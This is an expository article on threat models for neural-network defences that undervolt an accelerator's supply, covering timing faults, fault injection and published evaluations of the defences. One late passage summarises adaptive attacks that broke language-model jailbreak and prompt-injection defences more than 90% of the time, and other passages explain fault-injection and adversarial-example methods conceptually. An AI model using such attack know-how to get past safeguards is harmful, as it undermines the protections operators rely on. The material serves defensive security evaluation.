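# Threat models for adversarial defences that depend on an accelerator's supply voltage

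## Adversarial examples, fault attacks and supply voltage

Undervolting means running a chip below its nominal voltage, the supply voltage at which the manufacturer guarantees correct operation, without lowering its clock speed. Engineers do it to save power, but if the voltage is low enough, the chip makes occasional arithmetic errors. In recent years researchers have proposed using these errors to defend neural networks, since small errors in a network's computation may prevent an input that an attacker has tuned to deceive it from doing so. The supply voltage then becomes part of the defence, and any evaluation of the defence must specify what the attacker can find out about the voltage and whether the attacker can change it.

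### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the stock illustration, changes too faint for a person to notice lead a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a yield sign. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in its usual form. Let F be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a second input x′ such that

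‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and F(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the size of the change within a limit ε, and p determines how that size is measured. It is the number of pixels that differ when p = 0, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images when p = 2, and the largest change to any single pixel when p = ∞. In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes F(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

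The formula assumes that a small enough change never alters what the input shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers often don't fit this limit on the size of the change. Someone disguising a malicious program, for instance, cares only that the program still runs. They defend the formula as a minimum test, because a model that fails against these limited attackers will almost certainly fail against freer ones. The formula also gives robustness an exact definition: the average, over many inputs, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the limit, where loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Computing that largest loss exactly is usually infeasible, so the reliability of a published robustness figure depends on the strength of the attacks tested.

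A threat model states the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows, can observe and can do. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts goals more broadly into disrupting a service, corrupting its answers and extracting private information. Adversarial examples are a way of corrupting answers.

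The literature classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and trained weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

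Carlini and colleagues argue that every defence should assume the attacker knows how it works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its workings are public. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover it. This distinction matters for undervolting because its errors are partly fresh noise and partly a fixed trait of the chip.

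*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker knows or observes from what an attacker can alter. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test-time inputs, control of the source code, query access, and a limit on whether the attacker can change training labels. They do not include control of the hardware. Their taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform beneath the model to traditional cybersecurity, and Carlini and colleagues likewise put an attacker who flips bits in the weights outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. This division is sensible for software defences, but a defence that depends on supply voltage falls on both sides of it, because it uses the hardware to counter adversarial examples.

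### Making the hardware err

A fault-injection attack makes the hardware compute incorrectly without changing the input. According to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), such attacks were first used to break cryptographic devices and now also threaten neural networks, where an attacker may corrupt stored weights or intermediate values during computation. The basic result is a misclassification, which specialists in adversarial learning would call evasion. Fault injection can therefore be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example by the output alone, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats them as two threats to the same system.

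To use an adversarial example, an attacker only needs a way to deliver the input, and the attack affects only that input. A fault attack requires some influence over the machine, through routes that range from physical access to software, and it can corrupt the processing of any input the machine is handling, including inputs from honest users.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault injection, trace several of its main techniques to one mechanism, in which a signal inside the chip fails to settle before the circuit reads it. Undervolting defences rely on the same mechanism. A defender lowers the voltage to unsettle an attacker, while an attacker lowers it to corrupt a computation, and the two cases also differ in who chooses the voltage, how far it falls and for how long. Lowering the voltage is less precise than, say, aiming a laser at one part of the circuit. Liu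 and colleagues note that the supply voltage affects the whole chip, so an attacker who uses it has trouble placing a fault precisely.

### From lower voltage to a wrong bit

A chip works in steps, which its clock marks out. At each tick, small storage cells called registers sample the signals that have reached them. Between ticks, those signals travel through a chain of logic gates towards the next register. Each gate needs time to switch, and it needs more time when the supply voltage falls. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for the delay d:

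d ∝ V / (V − Vₜ)^α

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct, and α is a constant of the technology, typically between 1 and 2. As V comes down towards Vₜ, the bottom of the fraction shrinks proportionally faster than the top, and the delay climbs steeply. For correct operation the total delay along every path between registers must fit into one clock period T:

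d ≤ T = 1/f

where f is the clock frequency. Undervolting raises d and leaves T where it was. When the slowest path misses the deadline, the register at its end samples a signal that has not settled, and it may store a wrong bit. This is a timing fault.

In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated an accelerator, a chip for running neural networks fast, with 2-nanometre transistors. Its highest safe clock speed fell steeply with voltage, from 2.8 GHz at 0.9 V to 2.1 GHz at the nominal 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V. The slowest path therefore takes about 0.36, 0.48, 0.77 and 1.7 nanoseconds at those voltages. If the chip ran at 0.5 V with the nominal clock, a signal on that path would need 0.77 nanoseconds but have only 0.48.

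Engineers put up with the risk because of what they save. The power P that a chip draws is roughly

P = s·C·V²·f + I·V

where s measures how much of the circuit is switching, C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, and I is the current that leaks through idle transistors. The first term, dynamic power, usually matters most, and it falls with the square of the voltage. In the experiments of Omidi and colleagues on a graphics processor (GPU), a cut of about 22% in supply voltage at an unchanged clock speed went with a power saving of 38.8% for two of the three networks. The V² term alone predicts 39%. Slowing the clock along with the voltage would save power too and would keep the arithmetic correct, at a price in speed.

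When the supply voltage is lowered, the longest circuit paths fail first. On an ordinary processor, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, in *SecureVolt*, found faults in multiplication but none in addition, subtraction, shifts or simple logical operations, which all need shorter circuits. The eight lowest bits and the sign bit of the products never failed. Addition also fails when it is the slowest step in the circuit. In the accelerator of Maras and colleagues, the weak point is the accumulator, the 24-bit register and adder that keep a running total. Nearly all the simulated errors were in its top seven bits, which settle last because carries travel from the low bits to the high ones.

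By contrast, when Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication of two arrays of numbers a billion times on their GPU, they found nearly all the flipped bits in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits, and far fewer in the exponent, which sets its scale. An error in the low bits of a mantissa changes a value far less than one in the top bits of an accumulator, so two chips with the same share of wrong operations can do very different amounts of damage to a network.

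Low voltage also disturbs memory by reducing the margin between a stored 0 and a stored 1. Designers can limit this by giving the arithmetic array its own supply, as in the *GAVINA* (2025) accelerator. Undervolting the array then does not affect control signals and stored values, where errors could be catastrophic.

### Safe, critical and crash regions

As its supply voltage falls, a chip passes through three regions. In the safe region, or guardband, it makes no errors, because manufacturers leave a margin for heat, ageing and weaker chips. In the critical region, it makes occasional errors but keeps running. In the crash region, it stops responding. Undervolting defences that work during inference need the chip to operate in the critical region.

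Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, measured the safe and critical regions on three boards of the same model, each running five image classifiers. An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits its owner can configure after manufacture. On average, the safe region extended from the nominal voltage to a third below it. The critical region was much narrower, at about 30 millivolts. Within it, accuracy fell increasingly fast as the voltage dropped, and near the crash point the classifiers did no better than chance.

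The fault rate rises roughly exponentially as the voltage drops through the critical region. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports this for the memory of several older FPGAs, one of which reached 652 faulty bits per megabit just before it crashed. Fault rates also vary considerably between boards. In *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020), the worst board had about nine times as many memory faults at its crash point as the best, and a small network lost 3.46% of its accuracy on the worst board and 0.28% on the best.

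Chips of the same model differ too, because no factory makes two transistors quite alike. The spread in threshold voltage follows

σ = A / √(W·L)

where W and L are the transistor's width and length and A is a constant of the manufacturing process, so smaller transistors vary more. Low voltage then magnifies the variation. Suppose one transistor has a threshold 0.02 V above its neighbour's. When V exceeds Vₜ by 0.5 V, the difference takes away 4% of the margin in the delay formula; when V exceeds it by only 0.1 V, it takes away 20%. The effect shows in the simulations of Maras and colleagues, where allowing for threshold variation spread the errors from the top seven bits of the accumulator down to the twelfth. It shows in real hardware as well. The lower edge of the safe region moved by 31 millivolts among the three boards that Salami and colleagues tested, as much as the whole width of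 the critical region. One setting can leave a board free of errors and put its twin deep among them.

Modern transistors at low voltage switch faster when warm, so a warmer chip makes fewer timing faults. Between 34 and 52 °C, Salami and colleagues saw accuracy in the critical region improve with heat, while the edge of the safe region hardly moved. They expect a clearer shift over a wider temperature range. A defence therefore cannot rely on a fixed voltage to give a fixed fault rate, and a device taken from a warm room into a cold street may have a different error profile (where and how often a particular chip errs at a given voltage and temperature).

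### Why a network may still answer correctly

Suppose that one inference, a single pass of an input through the network, takes 4 billion multiplications, and that one multiplication in 100,000 comes out wrong. Then

4,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 40,000

wrong products enter every inference. If the faults are independent of one another, their number hardly changes from run to run (the typical deviation is the square root of 40,000, or 200), though their places may. The rate is not fanciful. As Islam and colleagues lowered the voltage of their processor, the number of multiplications before the first fault dropped from about a billion to about 100,000. At the mild end of that range the same network would make four wrong products per inference on average, and about one inference in 55 would have none at all. Their test repeated the same multiplications over and over, so a network's own mix of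 numbers could behave differently.

A network can often tolerate forty thousand errors, though much depends on their size. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit of a 32-bit number changes it by at most about one part in eight million, whereas a flip in the highest exponent bit changes it by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Each unit of a network adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands, so a small error in one product has little effect on the sum, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Networks also commonly replace negative sums with zero and keep only the largest value from each small neighbourhood of an image, so many errors are discarded along with the values they affect. The classifier reports the label with the highest score, so any remaining error matters only if it changes which label scores highest. On the GPU used by Omidi and colleagues, a trained network was almost exactly as accurate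 undervolted as at nominal voltage.

This tolerance has limits, which depend on the model and on which bits fail, so a fault rate alone is a poor guide to the effect on the model's answer. *NeuralFuse* (Sun, Hsiung and colleagues) simulated random errors in 1% of the stored weight bits, a much higher rate than in the example and in a more sensitive place. A standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 38.9% on a ten-class task, and from 73.7% to 4.6% on a hundred-class task. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into a game-playing agent made up of a language model that plans and a smaller network that carries out the plan. Both tolerated one wrong bit in 10 million, but at rates between that and one in 1,000 the smaller network held up far better. The planner is more fragile because a few of its internal values are unusually large, and a later step that rescales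 all the values together makes the problem worse.

Undervolting defences depend on the network tolerating fewer errors on adversarial inputs than on clean ones. On a clean input, the top class usually outscores the others by a wide margin. The hope is that this margin is smaller on an adversarial input, so that errors from undervolting change its predicted class first.

### The hardware state and four questions

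Software researchers write a classifier as a function of its input, or of its input and its weights, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* does. In the critical region that leaves something out. Write instead

F(x; w, h)

where x is the input, w the weights and h the state of the hardware: its voltage, clock, temperature and chip variation. The notation is not standard and serves here only for clarity. In the safe region h makes no difference to the answer, which is why most of the literature can ignore it. An adversarial example changes x while h stays as the defender set it. A fault-injection attack through the supply changes h and leaves x alone. Nothing prevents an attacker from doing both.

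The difference shows in the worst case each attacker can bring about. Let L be the loss, v the voltage setting, and E the average over whatever still varies at that setting. If the defender fixes the voltage at v₀, the attacker can achieve at most

max over x′ of E[ L(F(x′; w, h), y) | v₀ ],

with x′ inside the budget ε. If the attacker can also move the voltage, the limit becomes

max over x′ and v of E[ L(F(x′; w, h), y) | v ].

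If the attacker can reach v₀, the second quantity is at least as large as the first. How much larger it is depends on the range of v, and there is no standard budget for voltage as there is for pixels.

Any threat model for such a defence therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Does the attacker know the defence?
2. Does the attacker have equivalent hardware?
3. Can the attacker observe h or its effects?
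4. Can the attacker change h?

The label "white-box" settles at most the first of these questions. It means that the attacker knows w and, on a strict reading, the design of the defence, but it does not specify whether the attacker knows h. The second question is harder than it looks because another chip of the same model has the same circuit but a different error profile. The third covers everything from reading a temperature sensor to sending the same image twice and noticing that the answers differ. The fourth concerns capability, and a yes to the others does not imply a yes here. Someone who queries a remote service may know the defence perfectly but have no way to change its voltage.

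Published defences vary in how fully they specify the attacker. Majumdar and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole model, including its architecture and weights, but their threat model does not mention control of the voltage. Omidi and colleagues explicitly exclude fault injection. Carlini and colleagues propose that an attack should count as breaking a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. By that rule, an attack that changes the voltage does not refute a defence that excluded such attacks, though it may show that the defence is of little use in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models. A detection rate measured against someone who can only submit images is not comparable with one measured against the device's owner.

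## The case for undervolting as a defence when the attacker controls only the input

Someone who puts stickers on a road sign controls what a passing car's camera records but cannot reach the voltage regulator inside the car. Undervolting was proposed as a defence against this kind of attacker. Its proponents argue that the computing errors it causes disrupt a finely tuned adversarial input more than an ordinary one, that the simplest form of the defence needs no extra computation, and that the lower voltage also saves power.

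Two groups proposed undervolting as a defence in 2021. Majumdar and colleagues at Ohio State University used an FPGA, while Islam and colleagues used an ordinary processor. Islam's group published a first version of their work as *Lower Voltage for Higher Security* and the full version, *SecureVolt*, in 2023. Both groups tested only image classifiers from 2017 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how the defence would perform on current models.

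### An attacker outside the machine

Majumdar and colleagues assume that the attacker has "complete access to the DNN model, with full knowledge of the architecture and parameters" (a DNN is a deep neural network) and can "directly deliver inputs" to it. They do not mention control of the voltage. Their examples of attacks are altered traffic signs and patterns that imitate obstacles on the road. They designed the defence for edge devices such as phones and cars, which run the classifier on their own chip and have little power to spare.

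Islam and colleagues consider both a black-box and a white-box attacker. The white-box attacker also has the gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse. Neither attacker changes the supply voltage.

It is fair to assume that an attacker who alters a road sign controls only the input. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must respect the defence's stated threat model, so a defence may limit itself to such attackers. The assumption fits less well with the choice of edge devices, because a phone's owner has physical control of it and an attacker can buy the same model in a shop.

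### Why errors should trouble an adversarial input more

Several defences against adversarial examples that predate undervolting add random noise to the image. *Defensive Approximation* (2020) moved the errors into the arithmetic, using simplified multiplier circuits that are slightly inaccurate by design. Attacks built against an exact network transferred poorly to a network that used these circuits. The network needed no retraining, and its energy use fell by up to 50%. However, this defence requires a specially built chip, whereas undervolting could produce comparable errors on existing chips.

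*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses errors from low-voltage memory instead. It mixes six-transistor and eight-transistor memory cells. The six-transistor cells fail more often as the voltage falls, so their share of the memory sets the amount of noise.

A short calculation makes the earlier point about margins more exact. Let m be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and suppose that the errors in one run shift this gap by a random amount of typical size s. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, then

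P(label changes) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary photograph with m = 3s changes its label about once in 740 runs. An adversarial image with m = 0.5s changes its label in 31% of them. Real errors need not follow a normal distribution, so this is only a sketch, but it makes the requirement plain. The ratio m/s has to be smaller for adversarial inputs than for clean ones.

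*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), a later defence by the same four researchers at Ohio State, gives a geometric reason to expect this. Adversarial inputs tend to lie in small pockets of the space of possible images, where ordinary images rarely occur. A small disturbance can easily push such an input out of its pocket and back into the region of its original class.

By the same reasoning, the defence is weaker against an attacker who keeps altering the image until the wrong label leads by a wide margin, and the change may still be too faint to notice. With m = 3s, an adversarial image is exactly as stable as the photograph in the example above. Samavatian and colleagues tested such high-confidence inputs against approximate multipliers and reduced-precision arithmetic, which produce small errors similar to those from undervolting. As confidence in the wrong label rose,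 the share of adversarial images restored to the right label fell below 20% for most of these methods.

When Samavatian and colleagues raised the rate of injected errors in one network to its maximum, detection was high, but 80% of ordinary inputs also set off the alarm. They then matched the size of the error to the network's confidence in each input. To control the error this way, they dropped randomly chosen weights from the network instead of using hardware faults. *DNNShield* detected 86% of adversarial inputs on the VGG16 classifier and 88% on ResNet50.

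### From a chip's error profile to a defence

The manufacturer calibrates the undervolting defence of Majumdar and colleagues separately for each chip, because the critical region lies at a different voltage on every chip. The manufacturer lowers the supply voltage step by step while the chip runs a self-test, and records the error rate at each step. The device can then select the voltage for a target error rate.

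Next, the device adjusts the network to the errors its circuits make. In many accelerators, the same circuit always computes the same part of the network, so a slow circuit causes errors in the same places on every run, and the network can learn to compensate for them. This adjustment, called fine-tuning, uses a random sample of under 0.6% of the original training images. For the ImageNet dataset, that is fewer than 7,700 of about 1.28 million images.

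Each training image normally carries a single correct label. Majumdar and colleagues replace it with the probabilities that the original network assigns to all the classes, softened by a temperature T:

σᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. (This temperature is a number in a formula and has nothing to do with heat.) Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%; with T = 4 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The softened version keeps the order of the classes and carries more information about which wrong answers are nearly right. The fine-tuning then looks for the weights θ that minimise

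−(1/|X|) Σₓ Σᵢ Pᵢ(x) log Mᵢ(x; θ)

where X is the sample of images, P holds the softened probabilities and M is the output of the network running with errors. The sum is smallest when the network with errors reproduces the softened answers of the network without them. The chip runs undervolted while the network computes its outputs and returns to nominal voltage for the weight updates, because errors there would corrupt the weights themselves.

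After this preparation there are two ways to use the chip. In the correction design, the device runs the tuned network once, undervolted, and accepts whatever label comes out. This takes no more time than an unprotected network and less energy. In the detection design, the device runs the original network at nominal voltage, then the tuned network undervolted, and compares the labels. With w for the original weights, w′ for the tuned ones, h₀ for the hardware at nominal voltage and h₁ for the hardware undervolted, it flags an input x when

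F(x; w, h₀) ≠ F(x; w′, h₁).

The two passes double the computing time. They also differ in both voltage and weights. A tuned network may disagree with the original on some adversarial inputs even when neither makes an arithmetic error. All three variants that Majumdar and colleagues compare include such errors, so their figures do not separate the effect of the voltage from that of the tuning.

### Detection, correction and their price

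Majumdar and colleagues tested VGG16 on ImageNet and a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For each dataset, they used 1,000 ordinary images and 100 adversarial images per attack, with ten attack variants on ImageNet and eight on CIFAR-10. If the true rate is 50%, a rate measured on 100 images will often be off by 5 points and occasionally by 10.

In a simple average over the ten attacks, the correction design gave the right label to 50–55% of adversarial inputs, and the detection design caught 90% of them on VGG16 and 77% on DenseNet. The VGG16 results with half the bits flipped in each affected value show that these averages depend heavily on the fine-tuning.

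| Variant | Ordinary inputs handled correctly | Adversarial inputs detected | Adversarial inputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervolting alone | 77.4% | 91.8% | 18.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0% | 87.1% | 51.4% |
| With softened labels | 89.9% | 92.4% | 52.4% |

Without tuning, the errors from undervolting remove the attacker's label nine times in ten but restore the correct one less than once in five, and they cause the model to misclassify nearly a quarter of ordinary inputs. Tuning nearly triples the correction rate. The softened labels then help mainly with detection.

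The defence also works better against some attacker goals than others, as the gap between the last two columns shows. Of every 100 adversarial inputs in the bottom row, about 52 get the right label, 8 keep the original wrong label and 40 get a different wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label therefore succeeds about 8 times. If any wrong label will do, the attacker succeeds about 48 times, unless the device uses the detection design and rejects the input.

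Results also differ between attacks. The defence did best against the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and the related EAD attack, which both search over many steps for a small change that works. It did worst against the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the image in one step; in the bottom row it detected 70% of those inputs and corrected 10%. Margins alone don't easily explain this. On ImageNet, FGSM produced the least confident wrong answers of any attack, at 64% on average, while one EAD variant reached 100% confidence and the defence still detected every example. So the size of s must vary between attacks as well as m, perhaps because a longer search ends at a more delicately balanced image. Majumdar and colleagues concentrate on C&W and EAD because, they argue, other methods, such as training on adversarial examples, already deal with the older attacks and can run alongside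 undervolting.

At higher error rates, the defence detects more attacks, but the network mishandles more ordinary inputs. The error rate here is the percentage of wrong values among those that one layer of the network passes to the next. On ImageNet, average detection rose from 81% at an error rate of 0.02% to 97% at 2%. At the higher rate, the tuned network still handled 80% of ordinary inputs correctly, but the untuned one handled almost none correctly.

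A loss of 10% on ordinary inputs matters more than it seems to if attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the detector catches 92% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 92 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,990 of the others, so about one alarm in 110 is genuine. A phone can respond to an alarm by prompting its user to take another photograph, but a car would need a better way to handle false alarms.

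The case for undervolting rests partly on the drawbacks of other defences. Feature squeezing, a software defence, simplifies the image in several ways and checks whether the label changes. It needs four models and takes three to four times the computation. With only one of its filters, it detected 79% of attacks on ImageNet and 85% on CIFAR-10. Undervolting detected 85% and 81%, with nearly the same loss of ordinary inputs. Together, the two detected 92% and 90%, with slightly more ordinary inputs lost, so a designer who already uses one has some reason to add the other.

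Majumdar and colleagues measured energy use on a real FPGA board. At three voltages in the critical region, one undervolted pass used between 67% and 72% of the energy of a normal pass. Detection also needs a normal pass, so in total it uses about 170% of the energy of a normal pass alone.

Most of the power saving from undervolting comes from removing the safety margin, before any errors occur. When Salami and colleagues undervolted a similar board, removing the margin gave 2.6 times as much work per watt with no errors. Going further, into the critical region, improved that figure by another 43%. For the same work, the first step cuts power by about 62%, and the second brings the total saving to 73%. An owner who cares only about power can stop at the edge of the safe region, so the defence should be compared with a chip that already runs there.

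### *SecureVolt* and fresh randomness

Fine-tuning works only if a chip repeats its errors, whereas Islam and colleagues want errors that change from run to run, so that the attacker faces a slightly different network each time. They call this a moving-target defence. They propose to apply it to a trained network by lowering the voltage, which requires no retraining or new hardware.

To test whether undervolting causes such errors, the researchers lowered the supply voltage of an Intel laptop processor in one-millivolt steps and repeated the same multiplication with the same numbers. Within a window of about 40 millivolts, products were sometimes wrong, and in different places each time. A pair of numbers that gave a wrong product in one run sometimes gave the right one in the next. As the earlier account of timing faults described, only multiplication failed, and the errors never affected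 the lowest bits or the sign bit. Lowering the voltage made the errors more frequent, so a defender can control their rate.

Islam and colleagues explain the randomness partly by the fact that some numbers take slower paths through the multiplier than others. This accounts for why only some pairs of numbers fail, but not for why the same pair fails only sometimes. Their other explanation, small changes in the chip's temperature, can account for that, and it implies that the randomness of the errors depends on the chip's surroundings as well as its design.

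For the security tests, the white-box attacker used C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated and stronger form of FGSM. The black-box attacker used HopSkipJump, which needs only the final label. Islam and colleagues ran these attacks against the network with faults, repeated each test ten times because the answers vary, and tried four fault rates from one in a million to one in a thousand. The results for the version of C&W that limits the straight-line (L2) distance between the images, each at the fault rate that resisted the attack best, were these:

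| Network and images | Clean accuracy, no faults | Clean accuracy, with faults | Accuracy under attack, no faults | Accuracy under attack, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 85.3% | 0% | 82.5% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 84.8% | 10.05% | 81.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 10.4% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7% | 77.7% | 10.0% | 73.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.5% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 68.3% |

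MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 is a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10. The best fault rate was one in 100,000 for every network except LeNet-5, which needed one in 10,000. Other rates gave much worse results. The pattern was similar against HopSkipJump, where AlexNet rose from 5.5% to 79.6% in the L2 version. Oddly, the white-box attacker often did slightly worse than the black-box attacker, despite knowing more.

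At these rates, the attack lowers accuracy by only 2 to 4 points in the networks with faults, compared with 60 points or more in the others. Islam and colleagues report that the faults reduce clean accuracy by under 3 points for every network. For LeNet-5, that figure applies to the lower fault rate of one in 100,000, at which the network resisted this attack only 42% of the time. At the fault rate where it resisted the attack 82.5% of the time, it lost 13 points of clean accuracy.

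The attacker with the road sign is most like one who prepares the image on an error-free copy of the network and then shows it to the device. Islam and colleagues also tested this case. Under the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77% at the best fault rate, up from 10% with no faults.

These figures are far better than those from Ohio State. Both groups attacked VGG16 on ImageNet with the same version of C&W. Without tuning, the errors simulated by Majumdar and colleagues restored the right label to 6% to 30% of the adversarial images, depending on the attacker's target and the number of bits flipped. In *SecureVolt*, also without tuning, accuracy under attack came within 2 points of clean accuracy. The groups built their attacks differently and simulated different kinds of error, so neither result refutes the other, but they give very different estimates of how much protection undervolting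 alone would provide.

### Which errors came from an undervolted chip

Neither group ran its adversarial images through a network whose errors came from low voltage. Majumdar and colleagues intended to, and used an external controller to lower their FPGA board's voltage through the critical region, a window of about 12 millivolts. The program that schedules the accelerator's work crashed frequently in that region. They attribute the crashes to the board's embedded processor sharing a voltage rail with the accelerator's logic. To control the errors better, they instead injected random bit flips directly into the accelerator's 256 multiply-and-add units.

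The accelerator could not train a network either, so the tuning and the tests that depend on it ran in software on an Intel processor. The program flipped bits after each convolution layer, which scans the image for local patterns. Majumdar and colleagues compared the software with the FPGA on ordinary images and found that accuracy fell in almost the same way on both as the error rate rose. This is good evidence that the software reproduces bit flips injected into the hardware, but it does not show whether injected flips resemble the faults of an undervolted chip.

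Because they did not know exactly which bits would fail, they tried flipping one bit per affected value, then a quarter of the bits, then half. When the effect on ordinary inputs was comparable, detection varied by at most 4 points. The result therefore depends little on the number of flipped bits, at least when the errors fall at random places. The energy figures, by contrast, came from physical undervolting, at voltages where the board was prone to crash. A chip with a separate supply for the accelerator might avoid the crashes, but no single run showed both the energy saving and the protection.

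*SecureVolt* draws on three separate platforms. The faults came from the laptop processor, the accuracy figures from software that imitated faults on a server, and the power savings, between 10% and 41% depending on the voltage, from a circuit simulation of one multiply-and-add unit with 45-nanometre transistors. The laptop tests multiplied whole numbers, but Islam and colleagues used PyTorch, where networks normally compute with floating-point numbers. The same bit flips may therefore do a different amount of harm.

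There is a further difficulty with the fault rate, because Islam and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their method section puts the faults at the output of multiplications. Their experimental set-up puts them after convolution layers, and they rely on that version to explain why LeNet-5, with only three such layers, needs a higher rate. The two are very different. In the wider layers of VGG-16, each output is a sum of 4,608 products. If one multiplication in 100,000 fails, the share of outputs that contain at least one wrong product is

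1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁶⁰⁸ ≈ 4.5%.

If the rate counts layer outputs, the share is 0.001%, which is 4,500 times smaller. The laptop measurements fit the first reading better, since the processor made about one error per 100,000 multiplications at the lowest voltage in one test, but the explanation for LeNet-5 fits the second. Until someone establishes which reading is correct, nobody can say which voltage on a real chip corresponds to the best row of the table.

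Setting the voltage in *SecureVolt* would take more care than Islam and colleagues' phrase "drop-in solution" suggests. They acknowledge that each device needs its own calibration and that the voltage should change with the temperature. They also note that the defence cannot protect a model that computes with values close to zero, because undervolting does not affect the lowest bits.

Physical tests of this kind are hard but possible. Salami and colleagues took such measurements on FPGAs, though only with ordinary images. They warn that the main concern with simulation is checking its results against real hardware. Adversarial images add a further reason to check, because the whole defence depends on how large the errors are and where they fall.

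The GPU study by Omidi and colleagues, who include two of the three *SecureVolt* researchers, supports this. They observe that earlier defences of this type typically emulated their faults in software. On their own GPU, undervolting hardly affected a trained network's accuracy, even at the lowest stable voltage, and they applied it to training instead. They measured ordinary accuracy, so undervolting might still have changed the label of an adversarial image with a very thin margin. But a defence that works during inference needs errors large enough to undo the misclassification, and this chip apparently could not produce them without becoming unstable.

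## The case for assuming an attacker who knows the defence and has the hardware

Anyone can read the papers that propose undervolting defences and buy the kind of chip that would run one. Many security researchers therefore trust a defence only if it survives an attacker who knows how it works and can run it. A less informed attacker may fail only because they don't know something they could learn by buying one chip or reading one leaked document.

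### What may stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 essay on military ciphers. An army cannot keep the design of a cipher secret for long, because many people use it and the enemy may capture a copy. Far fewer people hold the key, and they can replace it soon after a leak.

A tester should assume that the attacker knows the whole method of an undervolting defence, including the low voltage, the calibration procedure and any fine-tuning of the network. Faults that occur at random on each run may stay secret, since not even the defender can predict them. The exact voltage makes a poor key. On the laptop processor that Islam and colleagues tested, an attacker who moved in one-millivolt steps would have only about 40 settings to try, whereas a modern cipher typically has at least 2¹²⁸ keys.

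In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make the same distinction for defences that use random numbers. Their attacker knows the network, its weights, the defence and the probability distribution of the random numbers, but not the numbers drawn for a particular input.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the attacker should also have plenty of computing power, because the purpose of a test is to find out whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can supply, so one that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours would fail.

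Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models. Some are meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, and others to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over the model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search methods with small budgets. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that reword the model's instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

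These figures come from software defences for a different kind of model, so they don't directly apply to voltage. But they show that a test proves little when its attacks don't account for the defence. Testing an undervolted network with images that an attacker prepared on an error-free copy has this weakness.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of "obfuscated gradients", their term for gradient masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable.

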